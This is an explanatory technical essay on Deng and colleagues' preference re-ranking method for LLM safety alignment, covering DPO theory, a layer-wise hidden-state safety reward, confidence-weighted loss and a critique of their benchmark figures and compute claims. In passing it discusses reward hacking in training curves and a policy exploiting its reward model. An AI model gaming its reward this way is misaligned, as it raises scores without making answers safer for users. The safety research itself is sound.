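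The argument for this starts from the reinforcement learning objective given earlier. For a single prompt and a policy π, dividing that objective by −β gives a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]$$

The formula for π\* given earlier multiplies each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and divides by *Z(x)*, so log π_ref + *r*/β equals log π\* + log *Z(x)*. Substituting this into the quantity to minimise leaves

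$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

*Z(x)* does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

For example, suppose the reference policy has only three possible answers to a prompt and β = 1.5, the value Deng and colleagues use.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Factor exp(*r*/β) | Product | Probability under π\* |
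|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Partial answer | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Harmful answer | 0.5 | −1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The products add up to about 0.95, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The order has reversed, and the harmful answer has gone from most likely to least likely. But re-ranking has not added any new answers. A fourth answer with a reference probability of zero, such as a helpful explanation of how to replace a lost card, would stay at zero however high its reward. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but this makes little practical difference. With a reward of 1, an answer that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts would appear about twice in a million.

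The ideal policy in this example also depends heavily on β. At 1.5, it still gives the harmful answer 27% of the time, because moving further from the reference would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always refused would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 2.41, for a total of −1.41. The reference policy scores −0.3 and the ideal policy −0.08. With β = 0.1 and the same rewards, the ideal policy would refuse more than 99.9% of the time, so re-weighting the reference policy can still change its distribution greatly.

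### Evidence on order and content

The formula for π\* cannot confirm Deng and colleagues' hypothesis, although they present it as confirmation. The formula describes the perfect solution to an optimisation problem, and it holds for every value of β, including those at which nearly all the probability moves to one answer. The hypothesis is about what DPO does to a real model in a limited number of steps on a limited set of pairs, which only experiments can settle.

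The main evidence against it comes from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, in which Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often preference-trained models gave the chosen answer of a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. For models including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Zephyr-7B-DPO, the figure was below 60% on most common preference datasets. On one of these, Zephyr-7B-DPO ordered 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after a correction for answer length. A perfectly optimised policy would have reached at least 98% at the median setting of β. The researchers also found that DPO training rarely corrected the order of a pair that the reference policy had wrong.

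These results don't transfer directly to Deng and colleagues' method. Chen and colleagues tested pairs from public datasets, so both answers may have been improbable under the model from the start. Deng and colleagues sample their pairs from the policy, so both answers are plausible outputs. But two samples from the same policy can still differ greatly in probability. If each token has a probability of about one half, an answer ten tokens longer than another is about 1,000 times less likely. In the example above, the ratio between two answers' probabilities can change by a factor of at most 3.8, which is far too little to reverse such a gap.

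Safety doesn't require a literal reversal, however. Suppose the reference policy gives the harmful answer 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. With the same rewards and β, the ideal policy gives the harmful answer 58% of the time and refuses 28% of the time. The order hasn't changed, but harmful answers have fallen by more than a quarter. Chen and colleagues' results don't contradict the useful part of the hypothesis, which is that training can move probability between existing answers.

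Those results do affect how to read a training log. Deng and colleagues track the share of pairs in which DPO's implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer. Chen and colleagues point out that this measures only how far each answer's probability has moved from its value under the reference model. If a harmful answer was 100 times as likely as a refusal and training reduces this to 50 times, the pair counts as correct, although the policy is still far more likely to give the harmful answer.

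The claim that content stays stable has better support. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the untuned Llama-2-7B ranked each token the chat model had chosen. That token was the untuned model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on tokens related to style, caution and refusal, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot", and they differed most near the start of an answer.

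This is only partial support, because agreement on tokens is much weaker than agreement on whole answers. Once an answer has begun with "I'm sorry, but", even an untuned model will usually continue with a refusal, so the two models agree on nearly every later token. But if the untuned model begins its answer to that prompt with "I'm" only once in 200 attempts, it will still rarely produce the complete refusal. A sample of eight answers would then usually contain no refusal for re-ranking to promote. Lin and colleagues also studied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whose combined effects may differ from those of DPO.

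Deng and colleagues sorted unsafe answers into categories of harm. They emphasise that the mix of categories barely changes when they keep the best one, two or four of eight samples instead of all of them. This shows that selection doesn't favour one kind of harm, but it is only weak evidence about training. Their figures for all eight samples before and after one epoch of training (one pass through the data) are more relevant. The share of unsafe answers that involved non-violent crime fell from 40.4% to 32.9%, while the share that involved privacy violations rose from 11.9% to 23.6%. Judging by the percentages, the researchers used about 4,000 prompts before training and about 500 afterwards, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. Still, the figures don't support the idea that training only reordered the policy's answers and left their content unchanged.

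The hypothesis should be most accurate for a policy that already gives safe answers fairly often. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it is less tenable for a policy that starts out toxic, where their method brought only small gains. A developer can check whether a policy gives safe answers often enough by sampling a few answers to each training prompt and counting the prompts that get no safe answer.

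### A safety score from every layer

Deng and colleagues score each answer for re-ranking using the policy's hidden states. They first checked whether those states differ between safe and unsafe answers. They ran pairs of answers through Llama-7B, recorded the hidden state of the last token at several layers, and reduced each state to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most without using safety labels. When plotted, safe and unsafe answers formed overlapping but visibly different clouds at several layers, and the separation was clearer in the 13-billion-parameter model.

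Their scorer, which they call a hybrid reward model, has two parts. The first is a set of linear support vector machines (SVMs), one for each layer. A linear SVM is a linear probe whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Each SVM takes the last token's hidden state at its layer and produces a safety score.

The second part is a softmax gate, which combines the layers' scores into one:

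$$R_h = \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_l\,s_l, \qquad g_l = \frac{e^{a_l}}{\sum_{k} e^{a_k}}$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *s_l* is the score from layer *l*, and the numbers *a_l* determine that layer's weight *g_l*. The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so *R_h* is a weighted average. In a three-layer model with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would produce a combined score of 0.63. The gate can give the most weight to the layers that best separate safe from unsafe answers, so nobody has to choose one layer in advance.

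To train the scorer, Deng and colleagues run the answer pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF through the policy, collect the hidden states *h_c* of the chosen answers and *h_r* of the rejected ones, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{R_h} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + e^{\,\mu + R_h(h_r) - R_h(h_c)}\Big)\Big]$$

Since −log σ(*z*) equals log(1 + e^(−*z*)), this is the usual reward-model loss with an added margin μ, which Deng et al. set to 1. A pair that the scorer orders correctly with a gap of 0.2 adds 1.17 to the loss, compared with 0.60 without the margin, so training pushes harder to widen the gap. Like other scores trained only on pairs, *R_h* has no built-in zero point that separates safe from unsafe answers.

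The scorer has few parameters. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the SVMs have 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 parameters in total. The gate adds 32 more if it learns one fixed weight per layer. A linear gate that computes the weights for each answer from all the hidden states would instead add about 4.2 million. A standard reward model the same size as the policy has about seven billion parameters, about 53,000 times as many as the scorer with the fixed gate and about 1,600 times as many as the scorer with the linear gate.

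This comparison leaves out the language model that produces the hidden states, which the scorer needs as input. But DPO already runs both answers of every pair through the policy to compute their probabilities. That step also produces the hidden states of the last tokens, so scoring a pair during training adds almost no computation.

### From sampled answers to a trained policy

The complete procedure has six steps:

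1. Train the hybrid reward on labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the hidden states of the untrained policy.
2. Sample *N* answers from the policy to each of a set of safety-related prompts.
3. Score the answers with the hybrid reward and build preference pairs from them, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one.
4. For each batch of pairs (four in their experiments), run the answers through the current policy, compute the hybrid rewards again, and convert the gap between them into a preference confidence γ.
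5. Update the policy with a version of the DPO loss that gives weight γ to the pair as labelled and 1 − γ to the same pair reversed.
6. Update the hybrid reward on the same batch, then return to step 4.

Steps 1 to 3 run once, and the loop of steps 4 to 6 generates no text. The method therefore uses less computation than online DPO, which repeats the equivalent of step 2 throughout training. The pairs start on-policy, because the policy has just generated them, and gradually become off-policy as the policy changes. Deng and colleagues also use the hybrid reward without steps 4 to 6, for best-of-N.

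The preference confidence in step 4 is a Bradley-Terry probability with an extra scaling factor α:

$$\gamma = \frac{e^{\alpha R_h(h_c)}}{e^{\alpha R_h(h_c)} + e^{\alpha R_h(h_r)}} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[R_h(h_c) - R_h(h_r)]\big)$$

If both answers get the same reward, γ is 0.5. If α = 7.5 and the chosen answer's reward is 0.2 higher, γ = σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

The loss in step 5 has an older purpose. Eric Mitchell proposed it in 2023, in *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*, as a remedy for mislabelled pairs. If annotators mark the wrong answer in a fraction ε of cases, DPO shouldn't push the policy towards complete certainty about any label. His conservative DPO, or cDPO, mixes the two directions:

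$$\mathcal{L}^{\epsilon} = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_c, y_r) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_r, y_c)$$

Mitchell's ε is a single value between 0 and 0.5 for the whole dataset. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes cDPO as the most representative method of training on soft labels, which give a probability instead of a winner. Deng and colleagues keep the formula but give each pair its own value, which represents how strongly the ideal policy would prefer one answer to the other instead of how often annotators make mistakes.

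### Where training stops

The effect of γ is easiest to see in the gradient. Let *u* be the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let *p* = σ(*u*) be the probability that the policy currently implies for the chosen answer winning. With 1 − ε = γ, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\gamma \log \sigma(u) - (1-\gamma)\log \sigma(-u)$$

The derivative of log σ(*u*) is 1 − *p*, and that of log σ(−*u*) is −*p*. Therefore

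$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{du} = -\gamma(1-p) + (1-\gamma)\,p = p - \gamma$$

Since *u* depends on the policy through β times the two log-probabilities, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,(p - \gamma)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term gives the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. While *p* is below γ, the factor in front is negative, and gradient descent moves the policy in that direction. When *p* reaches γ, the factor is zero and the pair no longer changes the policy. If *p* exceeds γ, the update reverses direction. Ordinary DPO is the special case γ = 1, where *p* can approach the target but never reach it, so the factor shrinks toward zero but never becomes zero.

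At the stopping point, σ(*u*) equals σ(α times the reward gap), so *u* itself equals α times the reward gap. Writing out *u* gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\big[R_h(h_c) - R_h(h_r)\big]$$

With α = 7.5, β = 1.5 and a gap of 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.0. Training stops when the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's reaches *e* (about 2.7) times its value under the reference policy. The formula for π\* gives the same ratio when the reward is α times *R_h*, so the loss's target for any one pair is the re-weighting that the hypothesis calls for. Chen and colleagues derived the same relation in terms of preference probabilities, with the ideal policy's ratio equal to the reference ratio multiplied by (γ/(1 − γ))^(1/β). A γ of 0.82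 can therefore reverse the order of two answers only if the reference policy made the rejected one less than 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one.

The value of α strongly affects how conservative the method is, but it is 7.5 in one version of the paper and 1 in another. The table shows what each value implies when β = 1.5. The ratio is the probability of the chosen answer divided by that of the rejected one.

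| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | γ with α = 7.5 | Change in ratio when training stops | γ with α = 1 | Change in ratio when training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.999 | × 148 | 0.73 | × 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | × 2.7 | 0.55 | × 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.18 | × 0.37 | 0.45 | × 0.88 |

The hybrid reward is trained with a margin that pushes it to score chosen answers more than 1 above rejected ones. If it succeeds on most pairs, then with α = 7.5 nearly every label is close to certain, and the method behaves much like ordinary DPO on freshly sampled pairs. With α = 1, the same pairs move the policy only slightly. Anyone reproducing the method would therefore do well to check the distribution of γ before comparing results.

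Deng and colleagues' training curves show the difference between a target the policy can reach and one it can't. The implicit reward rose gradually with preference confidence, but with ordinary DPO it jumped after about 1,000 steps and stayed high, while the loss collapsed and became erratic. They read the jump as a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its behaviour. The curves alone don't establish that, because ordinary DPO's loss always falls as the implicit reward gap grows. The two losses also have different minimums. The loss for a pair with γ = 0.82 can't fall below about 0.47, while ordinary DPO's can fall almost to zero, so a flatter curve isn't evidence of better training.

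Matching the ratio within each pair doesn't determine the whole policy either. In the three-answer example, the ideal policy refuses 41% of the time and gives the harmful answer 27% of the time, a ratio of about 1.5. A policy that refused 4.1% of the time and gave the harmful answer 2.7% of the time would satisfy that pair equally well, and it could give answers that nobody sampled the remaining 93% of the time. This is one way both answers in a pair can lose probability during DPO, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

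*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a related result about what it takes to close this gap. Its method trains the policy so that the difference between two implicit rewards matches the difference between two explicit ones, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. For a single pair, this has the same stopping point as the loss of Deng and colleagues. The paper shows that the method is equivalent to online reinforcement learning if the pairs come from a sufficiently diverse dataset. A handful of samples per prompt from one untrained policy only weakly meet that condition, especially when all the samples for a prompt are alike.

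### Pairs with a confidence below one half

A per-pair γ can reverse a label, which Mitchell's version of the loss never does because its ε stays below 0.5. If the hybrid reward rates the rejected answer as safer, γ falls below 0.5 and the pair trains the policy in the opposite direction. Suppose γ = 0.3. Before training, *p* is 0.5, so the factor *p* − γ is +0.2, and the update makes the chosen answer less likely and the rejected one more likely until *p* falls to 0.3. This is equivalent to swapping the labels and training on the swapped pair with a confidence of 0.7.

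This is useful for a dataset with wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a more recent method for training on noisy pairs, points out that most such methods weight, smooth or filter the pairs and don't directly handle a label that should be reversed or a pair with no clear winner. A per-pair γ handles the reversed label, but its effect on a pair with no clear winner is less obvious. At γ = 0.5 the pair has no effect at first, but if training on other pairs later shifts the ratio between its two answers' probabilities, it pulls that ratio back towards the reference policy's. This does little damage if the two answers are equally harmless, but it doesn't help if they are equally dangerous, because the loss compares them only with each other and never pushes both probabilities down.

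Deng and colleagues are inconsistent about ε, which determines which answer the policy learns to prefer. They set ε = γ when describing the procedure, but replace 1 − ε with γ when analysing convergence. Only the second choice fits the loss. With ε = γ and a confidence of 0.82, the labelled direction would get a weight of 0.18 and the reversed direction 0.82, so the policy would learn to prefer the answer that the reward considers less safe. Higher confidence would strengthen this effect. Anyone who implemented the procedure as written would therefore train a model to be more harmful. The experiments almost certainly used 1 − ε = γ, because the trained models gave fewer unsafe answers than the untrained ones. The printed gradient also omits the factor β, which changes the size of each step but not the stopping point.

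### A reward that learns from its own labels

Step 6 exists because the policy's hidden states change as it trains. A probe that separated safe from unsafe answers at the start may misread the altered states, a problem Deng and colleagues call representation drift. To address this, they continue training the hybrid reward on each batch with the ordinary reward-model loss. However, the labels in those batches came from the hybrid reward itself in step 3, and no person, guard model or separate reward model checks them.

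Label reversal can therefore hardly ever happen. The method marked the answer with the higher hybrid reward in each pair as chosen, so every γ is at least 0.5 at the first update. γ can fall below 0.5 only if drift in the hidden states or a change in the reward's weights reverses the order of the two scores. The update in step 6 makes this less likely, because its loss falls whenever the gap in favour of the chosen answer grows. The ability to reverse a pair would matter far more if people had labelled the pairs.

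The same update also tends to harden the soft labels. A wider gap always lowers its loss, so repeated training on the same pairs keeps widening the gap. With α = 7.5, a gap that grows from 0.2 to 1.0 raises γ from 0.82 to 0.999 and moves the stopping point from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 148. The policy's target keeps moving further away, and the conservative loss gradually turns into ordinary DPO. How far this goes depends on the reward's learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Deng and colleagues report that the hybrid reward and the implicit reward both rose gradually, and conclude that the preferences they train on stay stable, but training the hybrid reward on its own labels would also make it rise.

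Mistakes persist for a similar reason. Suppose the initial reward scores a courteous set of instructions above a blunt warning, perhaps because courteous answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were usually the safer ones. Step 3 marks the instructions as chosen, step 5 makes them more likely, and step 6 trains the reward to widen the gap between the two scores. Deng and colleagues monitor the hybrid reward's accuracy during training, but this would not reveal the mistake, because on these pairs accuracy measures agreement with the reward's own earlier rankings. *Robust Preference Optimization* warns that matching a policy to explicit rewards works only if the reward model is reliable, and proposes a pessimistic variant for when the right reward model is unknown.

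The update is still useful because it carries the reward's original judgments over to the changed hidden states. This keeps the reward about as good as it was at the start, but doesn't correct it. Mixing some human-labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into every update would also preserve the reward's quality and would add outside information, but it would require running a few more answers through the policy.

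A simpler option would be to read the hidden states of the reference policy. DPO already runs both answers through a frozen copy of that model to compute their reference probabilities, so reading its hidden states would take almost no extra computation, and they don't change during training. The texts in a pair don't change either, so the safer answer stays the same throughout. A probe on the frozen model could therefore compute a single γ for each pair before training began. Scores from the changing policy would justify their added complexity only if they measured harm more accurately as the policy trained.

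## What Deng et al. measured: safety, cost and side effects

Deng and colleagues tested their method on three models without safety training: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered prompts from the Anthropic red-team set, Do-Not-Answer and SALAD-Bench. Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge each labelled the answers, giving six unsafe rates per model, and the main figure is the average of the six. The training labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF rather than from either guard, so the method could not directly learn a guard's mistakes.

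### Unsafe rates for three models

Deng et al. compared the full method with four baselines. Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO both used PKU-SafeRLHF. Best-of-N left the model unchanged and used the hybrid reward to choose among its answers. Online DPO used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and sampled new answers from the policy in every epoch.

The table shows average unsafe rates. The last column gives the training computation the researchers report for the two 7-billion-parameter models, as a multiple of the computation used for supervised fine-tuning.

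| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 41.1% | 38.4% | 26.1% | none |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0% | 25.0% | 25.6% | 1.0 |
| DPO | 25.7% | 25.7% | 10.8% | 2.0 |
| Best-of-N with the hybrid reward | 25.1% | 36.3% | 14.4% | none in training |
| Full method | 21.4% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 2.1 |
| Online DPO | 17.1% | 22.6% | 4.8% | 688.3 |

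For Llama-2-7B, the full method closed about half the gap between DPO and online DPO. The drop in the unsafe rate from 41.1% to 21.4% overstates the method's effect. In a robustness test, Deng and colleagues applied the method to a copy of Llama-2-7B that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and all six unsafe rates match those in the main results. The method therefore seems to have lowered the unsafe rate by only 6.6 points, from 28.0%. If the DPO baseline started from the untuned model, the extra fine-tuning also explains some of the full method's lead over DPO.

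Most of that lead comes from SALAD-Bench, where the unsafe rate fell from 27.3% to 18.0% as measured by Llama Guard 2 and from 42.7% to 32.8% as measured by MD-Judge. On Do-Not-Answer, the unsafe rate fell from 28.0% to 25.3% with Llama Guard 2 but rose slightly, from 9.7% to 10.8%, with MD-Judge.

Online DPO is a strong competitor to Deng et al.'s method rather than the upper bound they call it. On SALAD-Bench, MD-Judge labelled 38.9% of the online policy's answers unsafe, six points more than for the full method. The online policy may have learned to exploit its reward model's mistakes.

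Two of the Qwen averages in the table differ from those printed in the preprint. The preprint gives 22.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 5.9% for the full method, but the six rates listed for each average 25.6% and 7.2%. The full method's two SALAD-Bench rates, 5.9% and 11.6%, are identical to those for DPO, so they may be a copying mistake. They would have to total about 9.6%, not 17.5%, for the printed average to be right. ACL has posted a second version of *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*, and readers who need exact figures can check them there. With either average, the full method beats DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The clearest gain is on the Anthropic prompts, where MD-Judge's figure fell from 25.0% to 8.8%.

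### Little gain at 13 billion parameters

For Llama-2-13B, the full method's average was only 0.4 points below that of supervised fine-tuning alone. That difference is far too small to mean anything, given how often the guards make mistakes. But the method did change the model's behaviour. The average hides large changes in opposite directions:

| Prompts | Guard | Supervised fine-tuning | Full method |
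|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team | Llama Guard 2 | 19.4% | 24.6% |
| Anthropic red-team | MD-Judge | 36.4% | 46.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | Llama Guard 2 | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | MD-Judge | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| SALAD-Bench | Llama Guard 2 | 24.6% | 16.6% |
| SALAD-Bench | MD-Judge | 36.7% | 37.4% |

The full method scored worse on the Anthropic prompts and better on Do-Not-Answer with both guards. A test on only one of these sets would have led to a confident conclusion that the other set contradicted.

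Best-of-N isolates the effect of the hybrid reward better because it involves no further training of the policy. Selecting answers by the hybrid reward lowered the unsafe rate from 41.1% to 25.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for the larger one. This is surprising because plots of hidden states had shown a clearer separation between safe and unsafe answers in the larger model. However, those plots pooled answers to many prompts, whereas best-of-N requires ranking several answers to the same prompt. A visible separation is therefore weak evidence that a score will rank answers well.

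Deng and colleagues respond that larger models don't necessarily produce less toxic text and sometimes produce more. That could explain a high starting rate, but not why selection helped so little, and the larger Llama started slightly lower. The larger model's candidate answers might have been too similar for any scorer to find a safe one, or the hybrid reward might have failed to score the safe ones highest. Ranking the same candidates with the trained reward model would show which explanation is right. Online DPO also gained little at this size, so the hybrid reward may not be the only cause.

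### The hybrid reward against a trained reward model

The most direct test of the hybrid reward compared how it and the trained 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked answers from the same policy. Deng et al. sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured how many of the top one, two or four were unsafe. They ran the test on the original policy and again after one epoch of training.

| Answers kept | Hybrid reward, before training | Trained model, before training | Hybrid reward, after one epoch | Trained model, after one epoch |
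|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 20.8% | 16.2% | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| Best two | 23.5% | 20.2% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| Best four | 27.3% | 26.8% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| All eight | 33.4% | 33.4% | 20.2% | 20.2% |

Before training, choosing at random would leave the unsafe rate at 33.4%. The trained model's top choices lowered it by 17.2 points, and the hybrid reward's lowered it by 12.5, nearly three quarters as much. Both scorers learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, so a difference in datasets can't explain the gap. The hybrid reward did well for a readout with a tiny fraction of the trained model's parameters.

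The two scorers were about equally good at discarding the worst half of the answers, but the hybrid reward was weaker at finding the safest one, which matters most in best-of-N. When a developer uses the scores to build training pairs, the policy can still learn from a chosen answer that is only among the safer ones, provided the rejected answer is clearly worse.

After one epoch, the hybrid reward's top choices were unsafe 1.7 times as often as the trained reward model's, up from 1.3 times before training. On about 500 prompts, that is roughly 60 unsafe answers against 35, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap may have widened because the epoch's training used the hybrid reward's own labels, or because easily recognised unsafe answers had become rarer, leaving subtler ones that a simple readout misses. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap between their reward and the trained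 one to their simple extraction method, which they describe as a trade-off between cost and performance.

Deng et al. also point out that the two scorers' top choices contained similar kinds of harm. But before training, selecting with either scorer barely changed the mix of harms, so two otherwise unrelated scorers could have produced equally similar mixes.

Throughout the 1,200 training steps, the answers that the hybrid reward selected were unsafe less often than the policy's greedy answers, which it produces by always picking the most likely next token. A second round of sampling and ranking might therefore have improved the policy further.

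The score is sensitive to which hidden states are used to compute it. On SALAD-Bench, the version that averages over all tokens selected harmful answers more often than random selection would have. High ranking accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs would not rule out such a reversal on other prompts, and the researchers say that how well these signals generalise across domains is still an open question.

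### Rebuilt pairs and confidence weighting

The full method differs from ordinary DPO in its training pairs and in how it weights them. To see how much the pairs matter, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with three standard objectives on the original PKU-SafeRLHF data and then on pairs built from the policy's own answers with the hybrid reward. The objectives were DPO, IPO and KTO. IPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared error that targets a fixed gap between the two answers, and KTO learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

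| Objective | Average unsafe rate, original data | Average unsafe rate, rebuilt data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| IPO | 28.6% | 22.8% |
| KTO | 29.6% | 26.0% |

All three objectives improved, by between 2.9 and 5.8 points, so the benefit of the rebuilt data doesn't depend on one particular loss. (The preprint also lists an untrained baseline of 34.8% for this comparison, but four of its six rates are the same as those for supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't affect the figures above.)

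The full method reached 21.4%. About two thirds of its lead over ordinary DPO therefore came from the rebuilt pairs, and the remaining third, about 1.5 points, came from what the method does during training. That includes the confidence weighting and the continual updates to the reward, whose effects this comparison doesn't separate.

The smaller part of the gain is also uneven across benchmarks. Compared with ordinary DPO on the rebuilt pairs, the full method lowered MD-Judge's unsafe rate from 42.9% to 32.8% on SALAD-Bench and from 33.5% to 27.6% on the Anthropic prompts. On Do-Not-Answer, the unsafe rate was higher under both guards, rising from 16.1% to 25.3% under Llama Guard 2. A developer who wanted most of the benefit with little added complexity could reasonably build the pairs once and then run ordinary DPO.

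It is less certain why the rebuilt pairs help. The researchers argue that the pairs reduce distribution shift because the answers come from the policy itself. But rebuilding the data also changes the labels and the quality of the chosen answers. Kumar and colleagues found that most chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe, whereas the best of several samples from Llama-2-7B is usually safe. DPO might have improved simply because it had better examples to promote. Training on answers from a different model, selected to be equally safe, would help separate the two explanations.

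### A policy that starts out toxic

Re-ranking needs some safe answers to promote. To test their method when safe answers are scarce, Deng and colleagues first made Llama-2 less safe by fine-tuning it on a dataset of toxic conversations, then applied the method.

Starting from the toxic policy, the method reduced the average unsafe rate from 48.2% to 44.1%. This is a relative reduction of less than a tenth, compared with nearly a quarter when the method started from the supervised fine-tuned model. Almost half of the toxic policy's improvement came from one of the six measurements, Llama Guard 2's labels on Do-Not-Answer. On the Anthropic prompts, the unsafe rate measured with MD-Judge rose slightly, from 59.2% to 60.8%.

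The researchers found that most of the toxic policy's top answers received negative safety scores, so the method could learn little about how safe answers differ from unsafe ones. They therefore start with supervised fine-tuning on safety data, which developers normally do anyway. This teaches the policy to produce some safe answers, which the ranking can then make more common. The researchers report that the two stages together take 3.1 times as much compute as fine-tuning alone, compared with 2.1 times for the ranking stage by itself.

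### Refusals, general ability and the quality of answers

Deng and colleagues tested for over-refusal on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers as full refusals, partial refusals or full compliance. They report that the method made the policy refuse more of the harmful prompts, and that best-of-N, with either the hybrid reward or the trained model, mainly produced more partial refusals. Their commentary doesn't include a refusal rate for harmless prompts, so we can't tell from it whether the method makes over-refusal worse.

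In the same test, versions of DPO that gave every pair a fixed confidence of 0.8 or 0.9 produced more partial refusals than the full method. The researchers suggest that a fixed confidence adds noise to the labels and pushes the model towards ambiguous answers. A simpler explanation is that these versions stop training earlier, so the partial refusals may just come from an incompletely trained model. With β = 1.5, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's can grow only 2.5-fold at a confidence of 0.8 and 4.3-fold at 0.9. In the full method, with α = 7.5, it can grow 148-fold for a pair whose rewards differ by 1.

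General ability declined a little. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 0.459 to 0.435. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so the model lost about 11% of its advantage over guessing. The researchers also used two existing reward models to score answers to everyday prompts from AlpacaEval. They describe the overall decline as slight and acceptable. A developer would find the 2.4-point loss harder to justify if ordinary DPO on the rebuilt pairs preserved more of the model's knowledge.

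The sample answers show a side effect of the training that refusal rates and exam scores don't measure. When asked how to get a fake identity card, the untrained Llama-2-7B warned that this is illegal and could lead to serious trouble. After training, it claimed that fake identity cards don't exist because the government issues all of them. Both guards labelled both answers safe, but the second is false. When asked for a named man's credit card numbers, the untrained model invented a detailed list of cards. The trained model replied that he had no cards on file, then advertised credit cards. This answer is harmless and better than the invented list, but the model had learned to avoid the dangerous content without learning to decline the request.

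Training also left some harmful behaviour in place. The trained Llama-2-13B still gave an insult for a person with many children, although it was milder than the untrained model's. Llama Guard 2 labelled both answers safe, and MD-Judge labelled both unsafe.

### The 300-fold saving

The abstract of *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* says the method avoids about 300 times the computation. That figure comes from dividing the 688.3 reported for online DPO by the 2.1 reported for the full method. Nearly all of the difference depends on one estimate of the computation needed to sample an answer.

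Deng and colleagues assume a prompt of 128 tokens and a total length of 512, and measure sampling in forward passes, where one forward pass runs the model once over a complete text of 512 tokens:

$$\text{cost of one sample} = \frac{(128+511)\times(512-128)}{2\times 512}$$

The model generates 384 tokens. The formula assumes that the model reprocesses the whole text so far for each new token, which is about 320 tokens on average. The total is about 123,000 tokens, or about 240 forward passes. The preprint rounds differently and gives 256.

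A backward pass, which computes the gradients, usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Fine-tuning on one answer therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and 688.3 times that is about 2,065 forward passes. Eight samples at 256 passes each account for 2,048 of these, which leaves only 17 for scoring the answers and all the training.

However, language models normally keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens they have already processed. Oakland University's teaching page *KV-Cache* explains that the model processes only the new token at each step with the cache, but reprocesses the entire sequence without it. Each token then passes through the model once, so sampling an answer takes about as much compute as one forward pass instead of 256. Online DPO would need about 25 forward passes per prompt in each epoch, which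 is roughly eight times the compute of fine-tuning and only about four times that reported for the full method.

Deng et al. also underestimate the compute for the full method, because they count the initial round of sampling as one extra forward pass. If the policy samples eight answers per prompt in that round, as it does in the online method, their formula gives 2,048 forward passes. The table below includes this round, on the assumption that scoring the answers with the hybrid reward takes no extra compute because generation already produces the hidden states.

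| How the cost is counted | Online DPO | Full method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 688.3 | 2.1 | 328 |
| One epoch, initial sampling included, no cache | 688.3 | 684.7 | 1.0 |
| Three epochs, initial sampling included, no cache | 2,065 | 688.7 | 3.0 |
| One epoch, initial sampling included, with cache | 8.3 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
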